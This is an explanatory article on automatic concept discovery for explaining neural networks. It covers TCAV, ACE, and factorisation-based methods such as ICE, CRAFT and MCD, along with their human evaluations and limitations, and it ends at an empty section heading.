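# Automatic concept discovery for explaining neural networks, from image classifiers to decision-making agents

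## What is a concept, and why search for concepts automatically?

Automatic concept discovery is a family of methods for explaining trained neural networks. A neural network learns a task from examples and stores what it learns as millions of numbers that nobody can interpret directly. Discovery methods search inside the network for concepts, which are recurring patterns that a person can recognise, such as stripes, a wheel or a patch of grass. They then estimate how much each concept affects the network's output. Unlike older methods, which test for one named concept at a time, they don't need a list of concepts beforehand. Most work so far concerns image classifiers.

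### Activations and the distance between them

Inception-V3 is a widely used image classifier. It sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, including "zebra" and "police van". Like other deep networks, it is a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the output of the layer below, and the last layer produces one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

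An input's activation at a layer is the list of numbers the layer produces for it. If the layer has *m* units, the activation is a point in an *m*-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, write $f_l(x)$ for the activation of image $x$ at layer $l$, and $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network, which turns that activation into a score for class $k$. The image's score for class $k$ is therefore $h_{l,k}(f_l(x))$. Most concept methods start by splitting the network in two this way.

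The straight-line (Euclidean) distance between two activations tracks how alike two images look to people. Distance between raw pixels does so poorly, because shifting a photograph slightly to the left changes almost every pixel but hardly anything a viewer cares about. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) compared network features with a large set of human similarity judgements. The features beat all the older similarity formulas by a wide margin, across several network designs and even for networks trained without labels. This finding justifies treating neighbours in activation space as examples of the same thing, though the way in which they are alike depends on the layer. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) reports that earlier layers of Inception-V3 are better at matching textures and colours,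 and later layers at matching objects.

### What a heatmap leaves out

Before concept methods, researchers usually explained image classifiers with feature attribution, which scores each part of the input, here each pixel, by its contribution to the output. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor et al., 2025) sorts these techniques into two families. Perturbation methods alter part of the input and measure the change in the output. Gradient methods compute the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures the effect of an infinitely small perturbation. Both produce a heatmap laid over the photograph, also called a saliency map.

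A heatmap marks a place in an image but does not show which property there affected the score. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) describe a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a standard classifier labelled "shovel". The heatmap highlights parts of the picture but does not explain the mistake. Their concept method traced the error to two patterns, which they interpreted as "dirt" and "ski pants". Ski pants were common in training photographs of people shovelling snow from a driveway. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) similarly describes an ox classified as a dalmatian, where the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score.

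Kim and colleagues tested whether people can draw the right conclusion from heatmaps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed in each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both, so the researchers removed the captions and checked whether accuracy held up. They then asked 50 people to rate, from heatmaps, how important the picture and the caption were to the network. People correctly identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. Kim and colleagues' own concept scores did match the known answer, but the comparison is a little uneven because the researchers read those scores themselves and did not show them to the 50 people.

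Heatmaps also explain one picture at a time. If the ears are bright in one cat's heatmap and dim in another's, the viewer has no principled way to tell how much ears matter to the class "cat". More recent methods still produce heatmaps but tie each one to a concept. For instance, *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) maps where each discovered concept appears and how it contributes to the prediction.

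### Testing a concept with TCAV

Kim and colleagues instead proposed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to the class "zebra".

1. The analyst collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs, runs both sets through the network and records the activations at a chosen layer.
2. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface through activation space, with striped images on one side and random images on the other.
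3. The vector perpendicular to that boundary (its normal), pointing to the striped side, is the concept vector $v_C^l$ for concept $C$ at layer $l$.
4. For each zebra photograph, the analyst computes how the zebra score changes when the activation moves a very small step $\epsilon$ along the concept vector:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x)+\epsilon v_C^l)-h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x))\cdot v_C^l$$

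5. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class images $X_k$ for which this change is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l}=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{x\in X_k}\mathbf{1}\big[S_{C,k,l}(x)>0\big]$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of images in $X_k$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if an image's class score rises and 0 otherwise.

If the zebra score rises for 90 out of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. TCAV uses only the sign of each change, so a concept that raises the zebra score slightly for every photograph gets the same 1.0 as a concept that dominates the decision.

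Any two sets of images yield some boundary and hence some vector, even when both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fit, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test rejected vectors for "dotted" that had scored high for zebras in one layer.

Most of the surviving results were what one would hope for, such as the relevance of red to fire engines and of stripes to zebras. Some were less comfortable, such as the relevance of "female" to "apron". The researchers also examined a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the network was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade, and it often graded grade 1 cases as grade 2. A doctor who saw this said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

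The name on a concept vector is less trustworthy than the vector's accuracy suggests. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a linear classifier for a concept such as "horse", collected horseless images that it wrongly accepted, and trained a second classifier with those images as its positive examples. Across 148 concepts, the second classifier still identified the real concept 74% of the time, even though its training included no examples of that concept. The ordinary classifier scored 81%, and guessing would score 50%. The two vectors also had similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). So a good part of a "horse" vector may represent whatever tends to surround horses.

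Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) show in *Explaining Explainability* how this affects TCAV scores. They built artificial images in which triangles were the only red shapes. Red then received a high score for the class "striped triangles", although the class did not depend on colour and the network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set. The network probably was not using red; the red vector also partly represented "triangle". They also found concepts whose scores pointed in opposite directions in different layers of the same network.

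### Why testing is not enough

TCAV needs labelled examples of every concept. Thirty photographs of a texture are easy to find with a search engine, but the skin-cancer concepts that Nicolson and colleagues tested needed expert labels, and they trained each concept vector on 70 images. Researchers have looked for ways to reduce this work. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic pictures of 41 concepts from text prompts and compared them with 3,860 real ones. They conclude that such substitutes still raise open questions. Other methods derive the concept vector from a written description, using a model trained jointly on images and text.

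The more serious limit, which cheaper labels would not remove, is that an analyst can test only the concepts that somebody thinks of. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the space of possible concepts may be unlimited, and that people bring their own biases to the choice. To explain the astronaut mistake with TCAV, someone would have had to guess that ski pants matter to the class "shovel" and collect pictures of them. The scores for wrong guesses would not have shown which concept to try instead.

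Kim and colleagues ended their paper by asking for ways to identify concepts automatically. Ghorbani, Kim and colleagues then introduced ACE, which cuts images of a class into segments and groups the segments by their activations. Automatic discovery moves the human work to the end, since a person must still look at each group and decide what it is, as Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) observe in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*. This has one advantage, because Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues remark that researchers often scrutinise discovered vectors, which come without names, but rarely question the ones they trained themselves.

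### Competing definitions of a concept

There is no agreed definition of a concept, and the disagreement has practical consequences.

Most authors describe concepts in terms of human understanding. Lee and colleagues define a concept as a notion that natural language can describe, such as "ear", "fluffy" or "fluffy ear". Ghorbani and colleagues list three requirements rather than giving a precise definition. Examples of a concept should be meaningful on their own, and mean roughly the same thing to different people. They should resemble each other and differ from examples of other concepts. The concept should also be necessary for correct predictions of the class.

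TCAV, by contrast, defines a concept as a direction in activation space. This definition is very useful because we can compute with it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) say that treating concepts as directions is a strong assumption, but one supported by a surprising amount of evidence. They accept that it may miss concepts that a network encodes non-linearly.

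Schut and colleagues represent concepts as directions, but they define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task, leaves out irrelevant detail, and can be passed from one agent to another. For example, someone who grasps "beak" can use it to identify birds. They test a concept by teaching it to another agent and checking whether it helps that agent solve a task. They studied AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, and looked for concepts that the program has and people lack.

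These definitions cover different things. A direction need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, as the vectors fitted to random images show. The network may also have no direction for a pattern that everyone recognises, either because it never learned the pattern or because it stored it in a non-linear form. The definitions differ most on new ideas. If a concept must already have a name in human language, then a chess idea unknown to grandmasters is not a concept, and no method could discover a new one. If transfer is the test, the idea counts as a concept once somebody can learn it.

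Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define a concept as a function that gives every possible input a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). They treat the network's internal representation as a separate object, so when people specify a concept in advance, researchers can measure how well the representation matches it. But any such function counts as a concept, including many that no person would find meaningful, so the definition doesn't determine which concepts are worth reporting. In practice, a discovery method first finds mathematical structure, and only a check with people can establish that the structure is a concept in the everyday sense.

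### Grouping by k-means

A cluster of activations can stand for a concept just as a direction can, and the simplest way to find clusters is k-means. The user chooses a number of groups, *k*, and the algorithm places *k* centres among the points, often at random. It assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the points assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Each round lowers, or at least never raises, the total squared distance between points and their centres:

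$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \sum_{z\in G_j}\lVert z-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

Here $G_j$ is the *j*-th group and $\mu_j$ is its centre. The procedure is fast, but the grouping it finds can be mediocre and can change with the starting position. It also puts every point in exactly one group, which is awkward for an image region that is both striped and furry. This is one reason later work turned to alternatives such as sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of several learned vectors.

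### Agents that act over many steps

A classifier gives one answer to one input, whereas an agent makes a series of choices, each of which affects what it faces next. At every step the agent observes a state, such as a chess position, and chooses an action, such as a move. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, $\pi(a\mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The policy is often a neural network, with layers and activations like a classifier's. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the trajectory, the record of one run, as $\tau=(s_0,a_0,r_0,s_1,a_1,r_1,\dots)$. The return is the total reward along a trajectory. Many papers give later rewards less weight, as *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) does with $G(\tau)=\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t$, where $\gamma$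 is the discount factor and $0\le\gamma<1$. Training searches for a policy that maximizes the expected return. In chess the only reward may come when the game ends, so a move's value may depend on what happens thirty moves later.

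## How does ACE find concepts in an image classifier?

Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE) takes a trained classifier and some images of one class, such as "police van". It cuts the images into regions, groups the regions, and returns each group with a score for its importance to that class. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues, 2023) describes ACE as the first automatic method for extracting concepts, and later papers still compare their methods with it.

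### Three requirements for a concept

Ghorbani and colleagues designed ACE to meet their three requirements for a concept: meaningfulness, coherency and importance. In the police van example, a region showing a tyre is meaningful but a single pixel is not. A group of tyres is coherent if the tyres look alike, and important if the network needs tyres to recognise police vans.

Reviewers of the paper by Ghorbani and colleagues liked the method more than the requirements. One pointed out that "car" is a meaningful concept even though two cars can look very different. The objection is fair, because if the examples of a concept must look alike, a method will tend to find textures and parts, such as tyres, and miss broader categories, such as vehicles.

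### Cutting up the photographs

ACE starts with 50 training photographs from the class "police van". That number was enough in practice, possibly because the concepts of a class appear in most of its photographs. TCAV, which supplies the importance scores, also works well with only 10 to 20 examples of a concept.

ACE divides each photograph into superpixels, which are connected regions of similar pixels. It uses an algorithm called SLIC, which works much like k-means but compares each pixel only with nearby centres. ACE runs SLIC three times on every photograph, to produce 15, 50 and 80 segments. Ghorbani and colleagues chose three resolutions to capture whole objects, their parts and their textures. The coarsest division might isolate the side of the van, and the finest a few letters of the word "Police". The three divisions give 145 segments per photograph, or about 7,250 for the class.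 Segmentation networks would cut more cleanly, but they are slower, and most cannot divide the same image at several resolutions.

Inception-V3 accepts only images of a fixed size, so ACE turns each irregular segment into a full image. It fills the space around the segment with uniform grey, which the network receives as zeros. It then stretches the result to the required size without keeping its proportions, so a tyre from the corner of a photograph fills the frame.

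### Grouping the segments

The network processes each enlarged segment, and ACE records the activation at a late layer called "mixed_8". Ghorbani and colleagues compared several layers and found that this one gave the best compromise between matching textures and matching objects. K-means then sorts the activations into 25 clusters. Enlarging the segments lets ACE match the same part at different sizes. For example, it put two car windows in the same cluster although one was twice as big as the other. Ghorbani and colleagues also tried two other clustering algorithms, but k-means gave the best results. One of the others typically produced 30 to 70 clusters, which they then had to merge.

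K-means assigns every segment to some cluster, including segments that resemble nothing else. ACE therefore keeps only the 40 segments closest to each cluster's centre. Since 25 clusters of 40 make 1,000 segments, it discards at least six out of every seven. It also drops whole clusters that are too rare. A cluster survives if it meets any one of these conditions:

- Its segments come from more than half of the photographs.
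- Its segments come from more than a quarter of the photographs, and it has more segments than there are photographs.
- It has more than twice as many segments as there are photographs.

With 50 photographs, the last two conditions require more than 50 and more than 100 segments, so ACE presumably applies them before trimming the clusters.

Asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van, so ACE keeps the asphalt cluster. If one van is parked on grass, the grass segments may also form a cluster, but ACE removes that cluster because all its segments come from one photograph.

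### Scoring the clusters

A surviving cluster may still be irrelevant to the network's decision, so ACE computes a TCAV score for each one, using the cluster's segments as examples of the concept and random images as the contrast. Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019) recommend more than 20 sets of random images for this step in the published code, *ACE*. Tyres and police lettering received high scores for police vans, while asphalt was unimportant.

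### Do people recognise the concepts?

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and tested the results with people. To measure coherency, they showed 30 participants six images at a time and asked which one did not belong. Fifteen questions used ACE's concepts and fifteen used concepts that people had labelled by hand. Participants found the odd image 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for the hand-labelled ones, compared with 17% expected from guessing. The two-point difference means little because both results are nearly perfect, but they show that ACE's clusters are visually coherent.

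To measure how meaningful the concepts were, the researchers asked 30 participants to choose between four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class. Participants picked the real concept 95.6% of the time. They then described it in one word. On average, 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% used one of the two most common words. For one group of segments, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

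A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, asked how similar the participants' descriptions were. Ghorbani and colleagues replied that two participants gave the same answer to 5.8 of the 15 questions on average. People could easily see that the segments belonged together, but they agreed much less on what to call them.

A later study got far less favourable results for ACE. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues showed 41 people a photograph with one region highlighted and asked which of five concepts the region belonged to. Participants answered correctly 43% of the time with ACE's concepts and 70% of the time with those from the researchers' own method, compared with 20% for guessing. Participants described only 46% of ACE's concepts as recognisable.

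The studies' results probably differ for several reasons. The newer task was harder because all five concepts came from the same class, and similar-looking concepts were easy to confuse. It also drew on the ten most influential concepts of each class. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that ACE sometimes returns incoherent concepts, but they found none among the top five for any of their 100 classes. Users should expect worse examples further down the list.

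### Does the network need the concepts?

The third requirement is that the network needs the concept, which a high TCAV score does not establish. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore tested this separately on 1,000 new photographs from the same 100 classes. They cut up each photograph as before and assigned every segment to the concept with the most similar examples. They then removed concepts one at a time, starting with the most important. Without the top five, the network misclassified more than 80% of the photographs it had previously classified correctly. They also did the reverse, adding concepts to an empty image, and the top five were enough to recover about 80% of the original accuracy.

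These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much of each photograph the five concepts covered. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, note that a method could get the sharpest drop in accuracy by treating the whole object as a single concept, which would explain nothing. They therefore measured accuracy against the share of pixels removed. On ten ImageNet classes, accuracy fell less sharply with ACE's concepts than with MCD's. ACE was at some disadvantage because it ranks concepts once for the whole class, while MCD ranks them separately for each photograph. Grobrügge and colleagues also measured accuracy against the share of pixels, and when they added concepts to an empty image, ACE's results were close to random.

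Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether the network needs the concepts to be arranged correctly. For each class, they made 100 images by scattering examples of its four most important concepts at random over a blank background. For 20 classes, including "zebra" and "liner", the network classified more than 80% of these images correctly, and for more than half of the classes it classified over 40% correctly. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. The network could apparently recognize a zebra from a patch of its skin. This fits earlier findings that image classifiers rely heavily on texture and small local features.

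### Surprises in the results

ACE identified the players' jerseys as the most important concept for the class "basketball", ahead of the ball, without anyone having to suspect jerseys in advance. Ghorbani and colleagues found jerseys in 48 of 50 training photographs they checked, so the network had learned a real regularity of its training data. The network would presumably be less reliable on a photograph of a ball lying in a driveway. In a less troubling case, the lights of a carousel mattered more than its seats.

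In *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*, Sauter, Lodde and colleagues (2022) checked whether ACE would expose faults they had planted. They trained networks on microscope images of skin tissue. In one experiment, they drew a small red square in the corner of every image that contained cancer. The network reached 100% accuracy, and one of ACE's concepts consisted entirely of segments showing the red square.

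In another experiment, the images with and without melanoma came from two collections that differed in staining and scanning. ACE found a single significant concept, and all of its segments came from the same collection. Sauter and colleagues admit that this would be hard to spot by eye. ACE also gave signs of two further faults, a shortage of cancer samples and a missing type of healthy tissue, but their patterns of scores were so similar that a user could not tell which fault was present. The researchers did not test a fault that depended on where something appears in the image, because ACE displays segments cut out of their surroundings.

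### Problems with the segments

Researchers have since changed every step of ACE, from how it divides images to how it scores concepts, mostly in response to the problems below.

SLIC uses only the colours and positions of pixels, so its segments don't depend on the network. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs*, argue that ACE therefore explains regions of the image rather than the network's internal concepts. For example, if a network recognised police vans by a blue light on a white roof, but SLIC always separated the light from the roof, no cluster would contain the combination. The same reviewer who criticised the requirements warned that nobody can debug a network using bad segments. In response, Ghorbani and colleagues agreed that the method should assist human experts rather than replace them.

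The grey filling causes a different problem. A classifier trained on whole photographs has probably never encountered an enlarged tyre on a grey background, so its activation may partly reflect the grey area or the segment's outline. Fel and colleagues and Elisha and colleagues both warn that filling can distort the results this way.

Sauter and colleagues found that their networks associated the outlines of the segments with cancer, which produced apparently random concepts and TCAV scores that favoured the wrong class. The problem disappeared when they covered random parts of the training images with grey, so that the networks learned to ignore grey areas. However, this solution requires control over the training, so it does not help explain a network that has already been trained.

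Stretching the segments also removes information about size. Ghorbani and colleagues expected this to do little harm, because earlier work had found that ImageNet classifiers are fairly robust to changed proportions. Size matters more in a factory, where a small hole may be part of the design but a large one may be a defect.

Posada-Moreno and colleagues tested ACE on a network that detected cracks in concrete with 99.9% accuracy. Cracks were the only significant feature in the images, yet 80% of ACE's concepts showed plain concrete. Most of the concepts that did show cracks scored close to 0, which would mean that a crack made the network less likely to classify an image as cracked. Their own method, which repeats each square patch at its original size across the image, found one concept in each run. That concept showed cracks and scored 1.0. They had modified ACE slightly by compressing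 the activations before clustering, but they attribute the poor scores to ACE's segmentation, filling and resizing.

They also identify a flaw in the scoring step. ACE compares enlarged, grey-padded segments with whole random images, so the two sets differ in scale and padding as well as content. The concept vector may partly represent these differences, and the TCAV score would then partly measure the network's sensitivity to the processing.

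### Problems with the clusters

ACE relies on a network's activations to measure visual similarity, and not every network's activations do this well. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020) applied ACE to networks trained on CIFAR, a collection of very small photographs, and QuickDraw, a collection of simple drawings. The clusters showed almost no consistency on either dataset. The only slight exception was a QuickDraw concept for "ant", in which two segments showed a blob with small tentacles. According to the paper, this is because networks trained on such data cannot replace a human judge of similarity, whereas an ImageNet network can. The sparse drawings were also hard to segment.

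Even on ImageNet, ACE can return what looks like the same concept several times. Ghorbani and colleagues describe separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny ocean, all with similarly high scores. They could not tell whether the network represents the three differently or ACE had split one concept. Grobrügge and colleagues give an idea of how common such overlap is. The share of recognisable ACE concepts fell from 46% to 38% when they counted only concepts that participants had given a distinct description.

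Sauter and colleagues got duplicate concepts when they asked for too many clusters and confusing mixtures when they asked for too few, and they chose the number by trial and error. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest adjusting the settings for each class, since a natural landscape may contain fewer concepts than a city street.

K-means also groups activations without considering how the rest of the network uses them. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, point out that a small change in an activation can cause a large change in the prediction. Two segments in the same cluster may therefore affect the class score quite differently.

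The filtering rules can also make ACE miss concepts that the network uses. Grobrügge and colleagues point out that ACE never measures how much information it loses when it discards segments and clusters. The rules favour patterns that occur in many photographs, but a network may also rely on a rare one. If a tenth of the police van photographs carried the same photographer's watermark, the network could learn to use it, and ACE would probably discard the watermark cluster before scoring it.

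Finally, ACE explains one class at a time, so covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes takes 1,000 runs, each with its own set of clusters to inspect. Tyres may appear under both "police van" and "beach wagon", but the results do not show whether the network represents them as one concept or two.

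## How are pieces grouped into concepts?

ACE's clustering assigns each piece to a single concept, whereas later methods let a piece contain several concepts in different amounts. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that ACE and its main successors all solve the same mathematical problem under different constraints.

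### One problem, several constraints

Suppose we have the activations of *n* pieces, each a list of *d* numbers. We stack them into a table $A$ with *n* rows and *d* columns. A discovery method looks for *k* concept vectors, which form the rows of a table $D$, and for a table $Z$ whose entry $z_{ij}$ is the amount of concept *j* in piece *i*. Each activation should be close to a weighted sum of concept vectors, $a_i\approx\sum_j z_{ij}d_j$, or for the whole table $A\approx ZD$. The method chooses $Z$ and $D$ to minimise the total squared error over all entries:

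$$\min_{Z,\,D}\ \lVert A-ZD\rVert_F^2$$

This is matrix factorisation, and $D$ is often called a dictionary. Without constraints the problem has infinitely many equally good solutions, because $ZM^{-1}$ and $MD$ have the same product as $Z$ and $D$ for any invertible table $M$. The constraints therefore determine which concepts a user sees.

- K-means, which ACE uses, allows one concept per piece. Each row of $Z$ contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so $ZD$ replaces every activation with the centre of its cluster.
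- Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the concept vectors to be perpendicular and of length 1, or $DD^\top=I$. It usually subtracts the average activation first, and the amounts may be negative.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires $Z\ge 0$ and $D\ge 0$. Concepts can only add to one another and never cancel.
- A sparse autoencoder computes the amounts with a small network, $Z=\psi(A)$, and allows at most *s* of them to be non-zero for any piece. The number of concepts *k* can be very large.

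A small example shows how much the constraints matter. A layer has only two units, and we look for two concepts in five pieces from photographs of police vans. Two pieces show tyres and have the activation (4, 0), two show asphalt and have (0, 4), and one shows a tyre on asphalt and has (2, 2).

K-means must put the mixed piece in one of the two clusters. If it goes with the tyres, the cluster's centre moves from (4, 0) to (10/3, 2/3), so the "tyre" vector now contains some asphalt. The total squared error is 16/3. Putting the mixed piece with the asphalt gives the same error, so the starting position determines which of the two concept vectors is mixed with the other.

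NMF reproduces all five pieces exactly and describes the mixed one as half of each concept:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\4&0\\0&4\\0&4\\2&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\0&1\\0&1\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

PCA needs only one vector. After it subtracts the average, (2, 2), all the points lie along the direction (1, −1). Tyres get a positive amount, asphalt gets a negative amount, and the mixed piece gets zero. However, the vector means "more tyre than asphalt", so the mixed piece appears to contain neither.

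A sparse autoencoder could produce the same concepts as NMF. But if it has three vectors and may use only one per piece, it can add a vector in the direction (1, 1) and treat "tyre on asphalt" as a separate concept. This also reproduces the data exactly.

NMF gives a clear answer here partly because some pieces show only tyre and others only asphalt. If every piece were a mixture, such as (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), the vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4) would fit perfectly, and so would (3, 1) and (1, 3).

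Fel and colleagues compared three of the methods on the last layer of several image classifiers, using ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each. The results for ResNet50, a widely used classifier, were typical:

| Method | Relative error of $ZD$ | Amounts equal to zero |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% |
| K-means | 0.66 | 95% |

PCA was bound to have the lowest error, because a theorem guarantees that no other *k* vectors can do better. But it looks for directions in which the activations vary, so it may miss a dog's head if every photograph of the class contains one. Its reconstructions can also contain negative numbers, which never occur in a layer that ends with ReLU, an operation that sets negative values to zero. K-means produces reconstructions that stay close to real activations, but it can't express combinations of concepts. Fel and colleagues favour NMF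 as a compromise between the two.

### Factorising the feature map

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, tested the same three options on people. Their method, ICE, takes its pieces from a layer's output instead of cutting up the photograph. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in an image, so the output of a layer is a grid with a list of numbers at each position. In ResNet50's last convolutional layer the grid is 7 by 7, and ICE treats each of the 49 positions as a piece. It then uses NMF to factorise the lists from all images of a class.

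ICE is called "invertible" because it can feed the reconstruction $ZD$ into the rest of the network and check whether the prediction stays the same. ACE can't do this, because it throws away most of its segments. ICE also needs little extra computation to get importance scores, because after the last convolutional layer, ResNet50 only averages over the grid and applies a linear layer. If $w$ holds the weights for a class, then concept *j* adds its average amount times $d_j\cdot w$ to the class score, and $d_j\cdot w$ is the same for every photograph.

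Zhang and colleagues ran this check for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and for 200 species in a collection of bird photographs. PCA preserved the predictions best, NMF came close, and k-means was worst. With 30 or more concepts, a classifier that used the PCA or NMF reconstructions lost 2 to 5% in accuracy.

People ranked the methods differently. Zhang and colleagues showed participants a photograph with one concept highlighted and asked them to match it to one of five concepts from the same class, each illustrated with examples. The 157 participants were divided among three methods and three settings:

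| Network and images | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74% | 66% | 38% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 63% | 45% | 40% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81% | 79% | 57% |

Participants would be right 20% of the time by guessing. PCA was clearly worse than NMF in every setting, but NMF's lead over k-means was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. The evidence that people understand factorised concepts better than clusters is therefore weaker than the evidence for the accuracy of factorised concepts. Participants also had little sense of when a concept had led them to a wrong answer. In the first setting, those who saw PCA concepts were as confident as those who saw NMF concepts but were right half as often.

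### Splitting a concept at an earlier layer

ACE and ICE both require the user to choose a layer, and a poor choice can merge concepts that the network treats separately. A classifier has to produce similar activations for all images of a class by its last layer, so the activations for different parts of an object also become more similar in later layers. CRAFT, which traced the "shovel" mistake to ski pants, returns to earlier layers when necessary to separate merged concepts.

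Fel and colleagues begin with the images the network assigns to a class, correctly or not, because they want to explain the network rather than the labels. They take rectangular crops, average each crop's activations over the grid, and apply NMF. To analyse a new image, they keep $D$ fixed and find the non-negative amounts that best reproduce its activation.

If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT splits it:

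1. It selects the 10% of crops with the largest amounts of the concept.
2. It runs these crops through the network again and records their activations at an earlier layer, where the blending has gone less far.
3. It applies NMF to the new activations, which gives a set of sub-concepts.

A user can repeat the procedure on any sub-concept that remains unclear, so each class gets a hierarchy of concepts.

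Splitting seemed to help a little when Fel and colleagues tested it on 36 machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople. Participants saw five crops and had to find the one that came from a different concept. Laypeople succeeded 61% of the time with the original concepts and 67% with sub-concepts. Experts went from 70% to 75%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In another test, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and about three quarters said it fitted the sub-concept better. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a narrower group will usually look more like any one of its members.

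CRAFT's concepts were more useful than ACE's in a larger experiment, in which people studied explanations and then predicted the network's answers on new images. A score of 1 means that people did as well as those without explanations. When the network had to distinguish huskies from wolves, CRAFT's concepts scored 1.38 and ACE's 1.15. When it had to distinguish two species of fox, both methods scored below 1, so the explanations seem to have made people's predictions slightly worse. CRAFT also differs from ACE in how it cuts up images and ranks concepts, so factorisation may not explain all of the difference in scores.

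Fel and colleagues also argue that ICE finds concepts tied to a location, so that grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom count as two concepts. That claim seems inconsistent with how ICE works, because it uses the same concept vectors at every position of the grid. The network's activations might still differ between top and bottom, and the averaging in CRAFT would hide that difference.

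### Concepts with more than one dimension

All the methods so far represent a concept as a single vector. The activations of wheels may vary in several independent ways, such as with viewing angle and lighting, so a method limited to single vectors might split wheels into several concepts. In multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), Vielhaben and colleagues define a concept as a linear subspace, the set of all weighted sums of a few basis vectors. A subspace with one basis vector is a line, and one with two is a plane.

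MCD finds the subspaces with sparse subspace clustering. It writes each activation as a weighted sum of as few other activations as possible:

$$a_i\approx\sum_{j\neq i} r_{ij}\,a_j$$

Reconstructing an activation takes the fewest other activations when they all lie in the same subspace as it does, so the non-zero weights $r_{ij}$ link activations that belong together. A standard algorithm then uses these links to divide the activations into groups, regardless of how close together they are. For example, k-means might separate the points (1, 0) and (4, 0) because they are far apart, but this method can link them because each is a multiple of the other. Finally, MCD applies PCA within each group to find the basis vectors, and estimates how many the group needs.

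Each activation is exactly the sum of one component from each subspace and a remainder perpendicular to all the subspaces. If the network's last step is linear, the class score is therefore the sum of one contribution from each concept, one from the remainder, and a constant. For one photograph of a police van, Vielhaben and colleagues interpreted the concepts as windows with livery, livery alone, blue lights, a building, and tyres. The two concepts that included livery contributed most of the score.

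Vielhaben and colleagues then compared how many concepts each method needs to account for half the squared length of a class's weight vector $w$. Over ten ImageNet classes, MCD needed 4.8 on average and PCA needed 146.7. This comparison makes MCD look better than it should, for two reasons. An average MCD concept has 44 dimensions, so MCD uses roughly 200 dimensions in total, more than PCA uses. A few example images also give people only a limited idea of what a 44-dimensional space contains. Vielhaben and colleagues also label the PCA version "ICE", although Zhang and colleagues had recommended NMF because people struggled with PCA.

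The comparison does count against requiring concepts to be perpendicular. When Vielhaben and colleagues forced MCD's subspaces to be perpendicular, only one concept per class still mattered much, and the method no longer separated a golden retriever's head from its fur. Training does not force a network's representations of related animal parts to be perpendicular in activation space.

### Keeping the predictions intact

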